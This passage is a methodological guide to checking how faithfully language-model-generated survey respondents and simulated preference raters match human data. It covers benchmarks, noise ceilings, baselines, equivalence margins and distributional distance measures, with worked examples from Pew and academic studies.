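# How to validate synthetic survey samples and simulated raters

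## What synthetic respondents and simulated raters are, and what it means for them to be faithful

A synthetic survey sample is a set of survey answers that a language model generates to represent a human population. A simulated rater is a language model that scores or compares texts, often the outputs of another AI system, in place of a human rater. Synthetic samples come from political science and market research, and simulated raters come from AI development, but they work in much the same way. Someone describes a person or a role in a prompt, the model produces the answer such a person might give, and someone uses that answer as though a person had given it.

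Synthetic respondents are attractive because asking people is slow and expensive. Qualtrics, a large survey company, and newer firms such as Synthetic Users already offer "silicon" respondents to market researchers, according to Mother Jones' *Polling has an AI respondent problem* (2026). Some pollsters refuse to use them on principle. Courtney Kennedy, who heads methods at the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, explained in its *Q&A* on threats to polling that Pew interviews only real people for its published figures and has tried AI respondents only as an experiment. Principle aside, a researcher can measure how close synthetic answers come to human ones, provided she knows how the synthetic answers are produced.

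### How a synthetic sample is made

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Americans think the United States or China gains more from the trade between them. She writes a prompt that describes a 58-year-old white Republican woman who lives in Ohio and goes to church most weeks. Including such a profile is called persona conditioning. She then adds the question and its answer options and sends the prompt to a language model.

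A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or a fragment of one, given the text so far. After this prompt it might assign 60% to "China" and 40% to "both equally". Software then draws one option at random using those probabilities, and that option becomes the synthetic respondent's answer. A setting called temperature, T, widens or narrows the gap between the probabilities. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the split stays at 60 to 40, at T = 0.5 it becomes 69 to 31, and as T approaches zero the probability of drawing "China" approaches 100%. A hundred copies of the same woman, asked the same question, would therefore split roughly 60–40 at T = 1 but all answer "China" at a T close to zero.

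The researcher repeats the procedure for thousands of profiles, and it matters where she gets them. The text on which models train does not contain Americans in their true proportions. Argyle and colleagues (2023), the political and computer scientists who introduced the term "silicon sample", dealt with this by taking profiles from a survey whose respondents already represented the population. If V is a vote and B a person's background, then

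P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds.

Borrowing real profiles corrects the second factor, the mix of backgrounds, but not the first. If the model misjudges how churchgoing Republicans in Ohio vote, that error will affect the total even when the profiles are perfect.

The responses then need some cleaning, because models do not always pick an option. When Argyle and colleagues wanted four words from OpenAI's GPT-3, it occasionally returned a short essay or nothing at all, so they wrote code to extract the usable part. The model version, prompt, profile details, temperature and clean-up rules together make up a configuration. Two researchers using the same survey and the same model can get different samples if they differ on any one of these choices.

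What comes out is usually a table of shares. The shares of respondents choosing each answer to one question, taken alone, form that question's marginal distribution. Sensible individual answers do not guarantee sensible shares, as Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) illustrates. Pew's researchers compared real and synthetic Americans on how well certain phrases describe President Donald Trump (figures in per cent):

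| Phrase | Respondents | Very well | Fairly well | Not too well | Not at all well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps his promises | Human | 16 | 22 | 21 | 40 |
| Keeps his promises | Synthetic | 5 | 48 | 44 | 3 |
| Stands up for what he believes in | Human | 38 | 27 | 14 | 21 |
| Stands up for what he believes in | Synthetic | 39 | 61 | 0 | 0 |

Each synthetic answer here is plausible on its own, since plenty of real people think Trump keeps his promises fairly well. But four in ten real respondents chose "not at all well", and hardly any synthetic respondents did. The results for the other phrase could easily mislead a reader who checks only the first column, where the figures are 38 and 39.

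The human figures are also uncertain. A different random sample from the same population would give slightly different shares, and this chance variation is called sampling error. Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal* reports a margin of error of plus or minus 1.4 percentage points for a survey of 8,512 people. The textbook formula for a simple random sample, 1.96 × √(0.25/n), gives about 1.1 points, but weighting and unequal chances of selection typically make the real margin larger.

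That formula assumes a random sample of people, so the small margin of error it gives for a synthetic sample means very little. On the trade question, 98% of Pew's synthetic respondents picked China as the bigger beneficiary, against 42% of real ones. With several thousand synthetic respondents, the formula would put a margin of about half a point around the 98%. Generating another million would shrink that margin but leave the error at 56 points.

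### How much the model is told about the person

The least detailed description is a demographic persona, which lists a few attributes such as age, sex, race and party. A backstory puts these attributes into prose, usually in the first person, and may add much more detail. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), describes work by Moon and colleagues in which a model first writes open-ended life stories and the researchers then match these to real respondents. The resulting answers came closer to the human distribution than answers from plain lists of attributes.

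A digital twin simulates one real, identified respondent. Its prompt may contain that person's earlier survey answers or the transcript of a long interview. In its 2026 experiment, Pew Research Center created one twin for each panel member it simulated. According to Pew's *Methodology* (2026), this pairing let the researchers apply ordinary survey weights, break results down by party or race, and see for which people and questions the model was wrong. In one of the three surveys, the cost of running the model, Claude Opus 4.6, limited them to simulating 6,700 of the 8,512 people who had answered.

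Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model itself. It trains a general model further on records of human answers, so that the model becomes more likely to give the answers people gave. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example called Centaur, which Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments and then tested on participants and experiments they had left out of the training data.

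The evidence doesn't consistently favor methods that use more information. Interview-based twins beat short demographic descriptions in one prominent comparison, by Park and colleagues, but *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) cites other work in which richer profiles did not consistently improve the match.

### Simulated raters

Developers train chatbots partly on human preferences. A person reads two replies to the same request and marks the better one, and that mark is called a preference label. To simulate the rater, a developer prompts a language model with the request, both replies and instructions about what counts as better. The prompt sometimes also describes the kind of person whose taste the model should reproduce. The model then outputs the label.

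Say the request is for help in writing to a landlord who has kept a deposit. Reply A is a short, polite letter; reply B is longer and threatens legal action. The model, prompted to judge as a retired nurse, outputs "A". The developer adds this label to a large pile of others and uses the pile to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a numerical score r. In a common recipe, the probability that A beats B is

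P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies with high scores.

The shares matter here as much as they do in a survey. If 60 of 100 human raters prefer the polite letter, the scores that best fit the labels differ by about 0.41. If 95 of 100 simulated raters prefer it, the scores differ by 2.94, about seven times as much. A check that compared only which letter won would find perfect agreement, but the chatbot would train on a mild preference as if it were an overwhelming one.

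The survey task most similar to simulated rating is coding open-ended answers, where a model sorts free text into categories. Rothschild and colleagues cite a study by Gilardi and colleagues in which ChatGPT was about 25% more accurate than human annotators, judged against trained research assistants' codes, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. Rothschild and colleagues add that researchers have adopted such tools with far less scrutiny than synthetic respondents receive, even though small changes in the prompt or model version can change the labels. Success at coding only partly carries over to preferences, because trained assistants can usually settle which topic a text is about but no one can settle which letter to the landlord is better in the same way. When raters disagree about preferences, the labels should record their disagreement too.

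### Algorithmic fidelity

Argyle and colleagues gave the field its first explicit standard of quality. By algorithmic fidelity they mean the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those within a range of human subgroups. They proposed four criteria:

1. Social science Turing test: readers cannot tell the generated answers from human ones.
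2. Backward continuity: the answers fit the profile in the prompt, so that readers can infer key parts of the profile from them.
3. Forward continuity: the answers follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
4. Pattern correspondence: the answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as comparable human data.

They set no numerical threshold for any of these, and asked instead for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups.

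Their tests used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In one study, they gave GPT-3 profiles of real survey respondents and asked it to list four words each respondent might use to describe Democrats or Republicans. They then showed 2,873 people a mixture of human and generated lists. These people thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the generated ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

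The best-known results concern votes. Argyle and colleagues took profiles from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, for three presidential elections. For each one, they recorded the probability that GPT-3 would complete a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for…" with the Republican's name, and counted anything above one half as a Republican vote. The tetrachoric correlation below estimates how strongly the leanings behind two yes-or-no variables are related. The last two columns compare average support for the Republican, as a share of the two-party vote.

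| Election | Correlation with real votes | GPT-3 | ANES respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.90 | 39.1% | 40.4% |
| 2016 | 0.92 | 43.2% | 47.7% |
| 2020 | 0.94 | 47.2% | 41.2% |

GPT-3's training cutoff, the stated end date of its training data, was in 2019, so the data could not have included the result in the 2020 row. The correlation for 2020 was still the highest of the three. The total was also the furthest off, by six points, which would be a bad miss for an election poll. A model can correctly sort people into likely Republicans and likely Democrats and still get the total wrong.

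The sorting is less impressive given that the profiles included party identification and ideology, since someone who knew only those two things could guess most American votes. The match broke down only for pure independents, most of all in 2020. Their party identification doesn't indicate how they will vote. Argyle and colleagues reasonably replied that independents are hard for anyone to predict.

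In a third study, which went beyond votes, researchers gave GPT-3 a real respondent's answers to eleven questions from the 2016 survey, had it generate the twelfth, and repeated this for each question. They measured the association between pairs of answers with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (the answers are unrelated) to 1 (one determines the other). The human and synthetic values differed by 0.026 on average. This is a close match, but each synthetic value paired a generated answer with a real person's answer. The study did not test whether a respondent invented from a few demographic facts would give twelve mutually consistent answers.

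These results were striking for a 2020 model and led to many further studies, but other researchers have since reported contrary findings with other models and prompts. Stronger models have not solved the problem. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that synthetic respondents in Pew's experiment tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look nearly universal.

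### Looking human, predicting humans, replacing humans

Argyle and colleagues report that readers could not tell the models' answers from human ones, and that the answers matched patterns in human data. They then propose that researchers might use such models before collecting human data, or without collecting any. These are three separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

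Saying that answers look human is a claim about how readers perceive them. For some purposes that is enough. A survey designer checking whether a questionnaire leads anyone to a dead end needs plausible answers, not accurate ones. But plausible answers can lack information that human answers contain. In the word-list study, judges could not tell generated lists from human ones, yet they guessed the writer's party correctly from 59.5% of human lists and only 52.2% of generated ones.

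Prediction is a claim about particular answers collected from people, and it has to specify what the model predicts, such as each person's answer or the distribution of answers. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues gave four models the profiles of respondents to a European survey on attitudes to AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest errors person by person, while other models sometimes came closer to the spread and shape of the whole distribution. Accuracy on one measure doesn't imply accuracy on the other. An average can be correct because errors in opposite directions cancel, and a model can rank individuals well while placing all of them too high.

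Substitution means using synthetic answers as if they were human data when no human data exist on the question. It needs an argument that agreement on questions already checked against human data will extend to the unchecked one. Hullman and colleagues call the usual form of this argument "validate-then-simulate" and maintain that even good agreement in the checked cases cannot rule out systematic bias in the new one. They cite a study in which Cui and colleagues repeated 156 published experiments with language models. The simulations reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but, depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among humans. A researcher with only the simulation would see a significant effect in both situations and could not tell whether humans would show it too.

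Unlike the two weaker claims, this one requires checking distributions, subgroups, relations between answers, performance on surveys newer than the model, memorised results, and stability across configurations. A researcher can avoid making this claim by using the simulation to choose which study to run on people, or by collecting a smaller human sample to correct the synthetic estimates.

A synthetic sample does not consist of observations, even if it passes every check. Rothschild and colleagues stress that a survey records what a person expressed, whereas a generated answer is a model-based approximation of what a person might say. They therefore avoid the word "sample" and write "synthetic responses". When a pollster such as Pew draws a sample, it picks home addresses at random from a list of nearly all of them, and this random selection justifies using the answers it receives to draw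 conclusions about people who were never asked. Prompting a model involves no such selection. Most of the literature still uses the word "sample", which does little harm as long as nobody attaches a margin of sampling error to the result.

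## Choosing the quantity to reproduce, the human benchmark and the pass mark before testing

Whether a synthetic sample is good enough depends on what it is for. Before looking at any results, a researcher therefore has to decide which quantity her study needs, which human data she will compare it with, and how close the two must be. If she decides afterwards, she will almost always find some measure on which the synthetic sample does well.

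### The quantity the study needs

The quantity a synthetic sample should reproduce depends on how the results will be used. A newspaper reporting support for a new tax needs the share of people who support it, while a campaign that wants to know whether renters like the tax more than homeowners do needs the gap between the two groups. A sample that overstates support by ten points in every group gives the correct gap, even though its share is ten points too high. An economist studying how support changes with income among people of the same age and education needs a regression coefficient. An advertiser choosing between ten slogans only needs their ranking, and a company filling in blanks in its customer records needs each person's answer.

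Statisticians call the quantity a study aims at its estimand. Naming it makes a claim of validity specific enough to evaluate, as *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) points out. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues sort the possible quantities into three kinds of validity:

- Predictive validity: each generated answer is close to the answer the same respondent really gave.
- Distributional validity: the generated answers, taken together, have the same average, spread and shape as the human ones.
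- Substantive validity: an analysis gives similar results on either set of answers. In symbols, A(Y, X) ≈ A(Ỹ, X), where Y stands for the real answers, Ỹ for the generated ones, X for the respondents' characteristics and A for the analysis, such as a comparison of age groups.

The company with gaps in its records needs predictive validity, the newspaper needs distributional validity, and the campaign and the economist need substantive validity. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues chose not to combine the three into one score, because any weights would be arbitrary and a good result on one could hide a bad result on another.

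Their test used a Eurobarometer survey, part of the European Union's regular opinion polling, from spring 2024. They kept respondents aged 18 to 65 who had not retired and had given complete answers, leaving 10,935 to 12,583 people, depending on the outcome. Each language model received a detailed profile of each person, from occupation and household to trust in institutions, and answered 18 questions on four-point scales. The researchers averaged the answers into three indices: general attitudes to AI, its perceived effects on working life, and attitudes to particular workplace uses such as monitoring or automated dismissal. As a reference, they trained conventional statistical models on the same information plus thousands of real answers, which the language models did not receive, and used them to predict the answers of people left out of the training.

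The table below shows the results for the index of general attitudes. Error is the root mean squared error on the 1–4 scale. In the columns for spread and education gaps, 1 means the same as among humans.

| Method | Error per person | Correlation with real answers | Spread | Education gaps | Correlation of country averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (reference) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.90 | – |
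| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.49 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 1.80 | 0.48 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.79 | 0.37 | 1.33 | 3.36 | 0.58 |

The best model depends on the measure. Claude had the lowest individual error, but its answers had little more than half the human spread. GPT came closest to the human spread but nearly doubled the differences between education groups. Grok put the education groups in almost the right order (the correlation between real and synthetic group averages was 0.98) but more than tripled the distances between them.

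The random forest predicted individuals best and had the narrowest spread of all, and this was no accident. A method that minimises squared error predicts the average answer for each type of person, and those averages vary less than people do. The law of total variance states this exactly:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

Predictions that assign one value to each profile X can capture the variation between people with different profiles, Var(E[Y | X]), but they leave out the variation among people who share a profile, E[Var(Y | X)].

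A perfect synthetic sample would draw each answer at random from the true distribution for people with a given profile, so its average, spread and group gaps would all be right. But its squared error against real individuals would be twice that of the best prediction, because the real and simulated answers would vary independently around the same average. If the random forest had found everything predictable in these profiles, the perfect sample's error would be 0.496 × √2, or about 0.70, which is worse than three of the four language models. A researcher who needs a distribution should therefore not reject a sample because it predicts individuals' answers poorly.

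Success on one topic did not carry over to another. On the index of workplace uses, all four models were too negative, by 0.26 to 0.69 points on the four-point scale, and GPT's correlation across countries fell from 0.48 to 0.19. Claude's was still 0.65, so it could tell fairly well which countries were more favourable, even though it placed Europeans as a whole too low. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues also ranked respondents' characteristics by how much each helped to predict the answers. Exposure to AI at work came first in the real data on workplace uses and fourth in Claude's. An economist studying how that exposure relates to views of workplace uses would care more about this difference than about the broad similarity of the two rankings.

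### The human benchmark

Matching a bad survey is weak evidence that a synthetic sample is accurate. Probability panels, such as Pew's, recruit people by random selection, while opt-in panels consist of people who signed up, usually for money. Pollsters often set quotas for opt-in respondents so that the sample has the right proportions of, say, women and graduates, but the sample may still be unrepresentative on characteristics the quotas don't cover.

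How much self-selection in the human sample matters depends on the quantity being reproduced. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant spent about two hours talking to an automated interviewer and received $60 for the interview and the first round of questionnaires. People who accept such an offer may well differ from people who don't. That difference hardly affects a test of whether each digital twin answers like the person it simulates, but it would matter a lot if someone used the same participants to check an estimate for the whole country.

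Paid online surveys also attract people who click at random and programs that fill in questionnaires automatically. If 4% of the public hold some unusual opinion and 5% of the respondents answer a yes-or-no question about it at random, the survey will report 6.3%. Programs that run on language models pull the human benchmark towards the synthetic sample. If a tenth of the supposedly human questionnaires had come from Pew's model, the human share picking China on the trade question would have risen from 42% to about 48%, and the synthetic sample's error would have looked six points smaller than it was. Surveys from before chatbots were common avoid this problem, but their results are more likely to be in a model's training data.

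The size of the human benchmark limits what a comparison can detect. On a question that divides people evenly, a synthetic sample that matched the true population share exactly would still differ from a random sample of 1,000 people by 1.3 percentage points on average, and from a subgroup of 50 people by 5.6 points. Sampling noise also affects the averages in studies that compare whole societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) estimates that about a fifth of the variation between its surveyed societies was sampling noise, so that even the true averages would have a correlation of only about 0.90 with the survey results.

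Finally, the people and the model must answer the same question. The wording, answer options and rules for processing answers should all match. If interviewers recorded "it depends" only when a respondent volunteered it, listing it as an option in the prompt changes the question. Missing answers need the same care. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues started with 16,835 people and dropped those with incomplete answers or profiles, so their benchmark may under-represent people who had no firm opinion about AI.

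### The noise ceiling

A person who fills in the same questionnaire twice will change some of her answers. No simulation can reliably predict those changes, so 100% agreement is the wrong target. The noise ceiling is the best agreement any method could reach, given that people are inconsistent and samples are finite.

To estimate people's own consistency, Park and colleagues had their participants repeat the questionnaires two weeks later. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American academic survey, people matched their earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 predict the same answers from different kinds of information about each person, withholding the answer to the question being predicted. An earlier version of the study divided the twins' accuracy by people's own consistency and got 85%, the figure Hullman and colleagues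 cite. With the current figures, the interview-based twins' accuracy of 69.4% is 87% of people's own consistency (69.4 / 79.5).

The last column below shows how far each method gets from the most common answer (0%) to people's own consistency (100%).

| Method | Accuracy | Divided by 79.5% | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 35.0% | 44% | below 0% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
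| Demographic persona | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

Giving everybody the same answer scores 75%, so a score of 76% is barely an improvement. The interview and survey data clearly add something, but the best result, which combines them, is better described as "two thirds of the way" from that baseline to the human benchmark than as "92% as accurate". Park and colleagues added this combined version after filing their original preregistration, the public plan for the study.

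Another problem with dividing by people's own consistency is that a method's accuracy can exceed it. Suppose a woman has no settled view on a question and says "agree" 70% of the time, at random. She will match her own earlier answer 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a method that always predicts "agree" will match it 70% of the time and score 121%. A score of 92% therefore doesn't mean that only 8% of the possible accuracy is missing.

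Correlations need a different correction. If two sets of answers from the same people correlate at 0.76, as they did for the GSS questions with ordered options, a perfect prediction of people's stable opinions would correlate at √0.76, or 0.87, with either set. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 for the combined version, which rises to 0.74 after they correct for inconsistency in both the people and the simulation. The corrected figure estimates the correlation between the stable parts of the human and simulated answers, so the 0.64 is the relevant figure for anyone using the generated answers as they are.

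The interval between the two questionnaires also affects the human benchmark. Over two weeks most changes are probably noise, but over two years many people change their minds. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses a ten-day interval for one survey and a two-year interval for another, and warns that the human figure is only a lower bound on reliability. Dividing by a figure that is too low makes the simulation look better than it is. The paper also counts excessive consistency as an error, since real respondents sometimes change their answers.

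An average can also hide very uneven results. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) reports that on Twin-2K-500, a dataset for testing digital twins, the language model's average accuracy was 76%. People repeating their own answers averaged 82%, so the model reached 93% of the human figure. Its accuracy on individual tasks ranged from 51% to 86%.

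Even high accuracy on every question would not show that the twins reproduce other quantities, such as the size of an experimental effect. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on their participants and on the twins. The combined version's effect sizes correlated at 0.92 with the human ones but were exaggerated by a median factor of 4.9. It could therefore help someone choose the most promising of several experiments, although a correlation across only five experiments is weak evidence. It would be a poor guide to how many participants to recruit, because the required number falls with the square of the effect, so an effect overstated 4.9 times leads to a study about 24 times too small.

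### The score to beat

The table above shows why beating uniform guessing is too easy a test. A useful baseline is the best estimate the researcher could make cheaply without a language model, such as the result of the last survey, a regression on demographics or a small new human sample.

Old surveys can predict people's answers surprisingly well. Park and colleagues took the most common answers from the 2022 GSS and predicted that every participant would give them. This was right 56.3% of the time on the 132 questions they could compare, not far below Claude's 60.4% with demographic personas on the full set. In their economic games, where participants divided real money, predicting the average choice for everyone produced an error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The twins' errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29, so using two hours of interview did not improve the predictions.

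*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) built its benchmark around such comparisons. It used ten questions from the GSS and sixteen from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries, with about 100 respondents for most questions. Its main baseline was a lookup table. For an American, the table predicted the most common answer among people of the same education, race, sex and political views in a separate half of the data. If there were fewer than twenty such people, it used a broader group.

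On the American questions, the table was correct 58.9% of the time and a logistic regression 62.2%. The best language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched the table at 58.9%, and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was correct about 50% of the time. On the questions about values, the table was correct 38.8% of the time, while the four models ranged from 17.0% to 27.7%, depending on the model and the form of the prompt. Using a larger model did not reliably fix this shortfall.

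Counting exact matches favours the lookup table, but this can't explain much of the result. When 60% of a group say yes and 40% say no, always predicting "yes" is right 60% of the time, whereas a simulation that answers yes 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time. On the GSS, however, the two Claude models changed only 1% to 3% of their answers when Chen and colleagues ran the same prompt again, so they were hardly drawing from a spread of answers. When the researchers asked for probabilities instead, all four models also gave the true answers less probability than the lookup table did, as measured by a logarithmic score.

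A better objection concerns what the lookup table knew. It had real answers to the very question it was predicting, and a researcher with a new question has no such table. If she already has those answers, a synthetic sample that merely ties with the table adds nothing to her knowledge of individuals. If she has none, a tie would be rather impressive, and the fair comparison is with a similar question from an older survey or with whatever small sample she can afford. On Pew's trade question, a hundred randomly chosen Americans would typically have missed the true share by about four points, against the synthetic sample's 56. (How many people a given synthetic sample is worth is a question for the methods that combine the two.)

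When Chen and colleagues asked for probabilities, the models' overall shares on the GSS came close to the human ones, but the same models exaggerated differences between groups. For half of the combinations of GSS question and characteristic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong group as the one most inclined towards the high end of the scale. A company that checked only the overall shares would approve the simulation and might then advertise to the wrong people.

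Some measures have no obvious scale, but human samples can provide one. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* splits each survey's respondents into two halves, draws a sample of the same size from each, and computes every measure between the two samples. The results show what good agreement looks like at that sample size. Statistical simulations offer a tougher comparison. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a copula, a standard statistical tool for generating artificial answers that are correlated the way real ones are, outscored the best language model.

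### The equivalence margin

Finding no significant difference between synthetic and human shares does not show that the two agree, although researchers often conclude that it does. The test only checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero, and with a small enough human sample it can miss even a large difference.

Suppose a researcher can tolerate an error of three percentage points in either direction. The table shows two possible comparisons, each with a synthetic sample so large that its random error is negligible.

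| Human respondents | Human share | Synthetic share | 95% interval for the difference | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.0% | 52.0% | −2.8 to 16.8 | −1.2 to 15.2 |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 51.2% | 0.2 to 2.2 | 0.4 to 2.0 |

With 100 people, the 95% interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but the synthetic share could still be 15 points too high. With 10,000 people, the difference is significant but too small to matter. Under a significance test, the first synthetic sample would wrongly pass and the second would wrongly fail.

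An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the error is too large, and the researcher has to disprove it. She sets a margin, here ±3 points, and runs two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out an error of +3 or more and the other to rule out an error of −3 or less. In practice, she can check whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin. The large comparison passes and the small one fails, but failing doesn't prove that the synthetic sample is bad, because the researcher may only need more people.

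A narrow pass margin may require a large human benchmark. If a question divides people evenly, a synthetic share that is exactly right needs a benchmark of about 2,400 randomly chosen people to have an 80% chance of passing at ±3 points. It needs about 5,400 at ±2 points and more than 21,000 at ±1. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) suggests a margin of 0.01 for experimental effects on answers that run from 0 to 1. On yes-or-no questions that is one percentage point, which few academic surveys are large enough to test.

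The margin should come from the decision that depends on the result. If a campaign will act only when support exceeds 60%, and it expects about 70%, it can tolerate an error of several points. The same error in an election poll could identify the wrong winner. Other ways of setting the margin are more convenient but harder to defend. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), which compares exam questions from different sources, chose 0.2 standard deviations partly because 0.1 would have required impractically large samples. The acceptable error then depends partly on the budget. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) bases its margin for annotation tasks on how much human annotators differ from one another. That works well when humans largely agree, but when they disagree a lot, the margin becomes so wide that a poor annotator can pass.

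The researcher has to fix the margin and the configuration she will test before she sees the data, because a slightly different margin can reverse the verdict, and someone who picks the margin afterwards can always find one that works. In a study of audio software, *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), the 90% interval for the difference between two systems ran from 0.002 to 0.229 on a five-point scale. The systems counted as equivalent at the chosen margin of 0.25, but would not have at 0.20. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the smallest margin each result would have passed and claiming only that the data exclude larger effects. One comparison with 33 observations found a difference of just −0.08 standard deviations, but the paper calls it inconclusive because the smallest margin it could pass was ±0.43.

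A margin can also be so wide that a useless simulation passes. In one of Park and colleagues' five experiments, the treatment changed the human average by 0.04 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.06. At a margin of ±0.15, a simulation in which nobody reacted to the treatment would pass an equivalence test, while the demographic personas, which produced an effect of 0.23, would fail. The researcher should therefore put her baselines, such as "no effect" or last year's survey, through the same test as the synthetic sample. If a baseline passes too, the synthetic sample's pass is no evidence that the language model contributed anything.

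## Comparing the distribution of answers

In January 2026, Pew asked Americans whether abortion should be legal in all cases, legal in most, illegal in most or illegal in all. It then put the question to two synthetic samples, one generated with Claude Opus 4.6 and the other with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) gives the results, in per cent:

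| Respondents | Legal in all cases | Legal in most | Illegal in most | Illegal in all | Legal, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23 | 37 | 28 | 11 | 60 |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 | 49 | 37 | 0 | 62 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16 | 32 | 49 | 4 | 48 |

About one American in nine wants abortion to be illegal in all cases, but the Opus sample contains almost nobody who does. The total alone hides this gap, because it is off by only two points. The gap looks more serious on some measures than on others.

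In the formulas below, pᵢ is the share of people who chose answer i, qᵢ is the synthetic share, and K is the number of answer options. Rounding makes the published figures add up to 99% or 101%, so every calculation except the mean absolute error first rescales them to add up to one.

### Measures that ignore the order of the answers

The mean absolute error is the average gap between the human and synthetic shares:

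MAE = (1/K) × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Opus was off by 10, 12, 9 and 11 points on the four answers, an average of 10.5. Pew Research Center (2023) used the same kind of average to compare surveys with known benchmarks such as election results. This average is easy to explain, but it depends on how many answers the question offers. If the abortion question had a fifth option that neither people nor the model ever chose, the error would fall to 8.4 points, though the sample would be no better. The worst possible error is 100 points on a question with two answers and 50 on a question with four, so an average over a whole questionnaire mixes different scales.

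Total variation avoids this problem by always dividing by two:

TV = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The total variation distance for Opus is 0.21, which means that at least 21% of the synthetic respondents would have to change their answers for the two distributions to match. This measure ignores how far the answers would have to move. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which every human answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" and a model that always answers "not at all" are then equally wrong by this measure, although "a fair amount" is closer to the human answer.

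The Kullback–Leibler divergence comes from information theory:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much worse the synthetic shares predict a randomly chosen person's answer than the true shares would, in logarithmic units called nats. For Opus it is infinite, because 11% of people chose "illegal in all cases", which had a share of 0% in the synthetic sample. The measure is therefore very sensitive to rare answers. Pew's 0% is rounded, so a few of the 6,700 synthetic respondents may have chosen that answer. If one had, the divergence would be about 0.68, and if ten had, about 0.43, although both samples would look identical in a table of whole percentages. Researchers often add a small constant to every share to avoid infinities, but then the size of the constant largely determines the result. The divergence also depends on the direction of the comparison,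 and it is only 0.17 when measured from the synthetic answers to the human ones.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint, m = ½(p + q):

JS = ½ × KL(p‖m) + ½ × KL(q‖m)

The midpoint is zero only where both shares are zero, so the result is always finite. For Opus it is 0.053 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), which compared models with 100 human labels per example, preferred the square root of this quantity to Kullback–Leibler because it is symmetric and bounded. The square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance, and papers abbreviate both the distance and the divergence to "JSD". Some also use logarithms to base 2. Papers could therefore report 0.05, 0.08, 0.23 or 0.28 for the same abortion figures, and readers can't compare two papers without knowing which definition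 each one uses.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) was an early paper to apply this distance to opinion surveys. *CultureBank* (2024), which follows its settings, asks a model how someone from a given country would answer and records the probability of each option. Its score is one minus the distance between those probabilities and the country's real answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, √(1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)), for Asian public opinion. The Hellinger distance is 0.26 for Opus on abortion. Reordering the four answers in the same way in both samples would not change any of these measures.

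### Measures that use the order

For answers on a scale, Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance. Let Pₖ and Qₖ be the human and synthetic shares choosing answer k or any answer before it. Then

W = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|, summed over every answer but the last.

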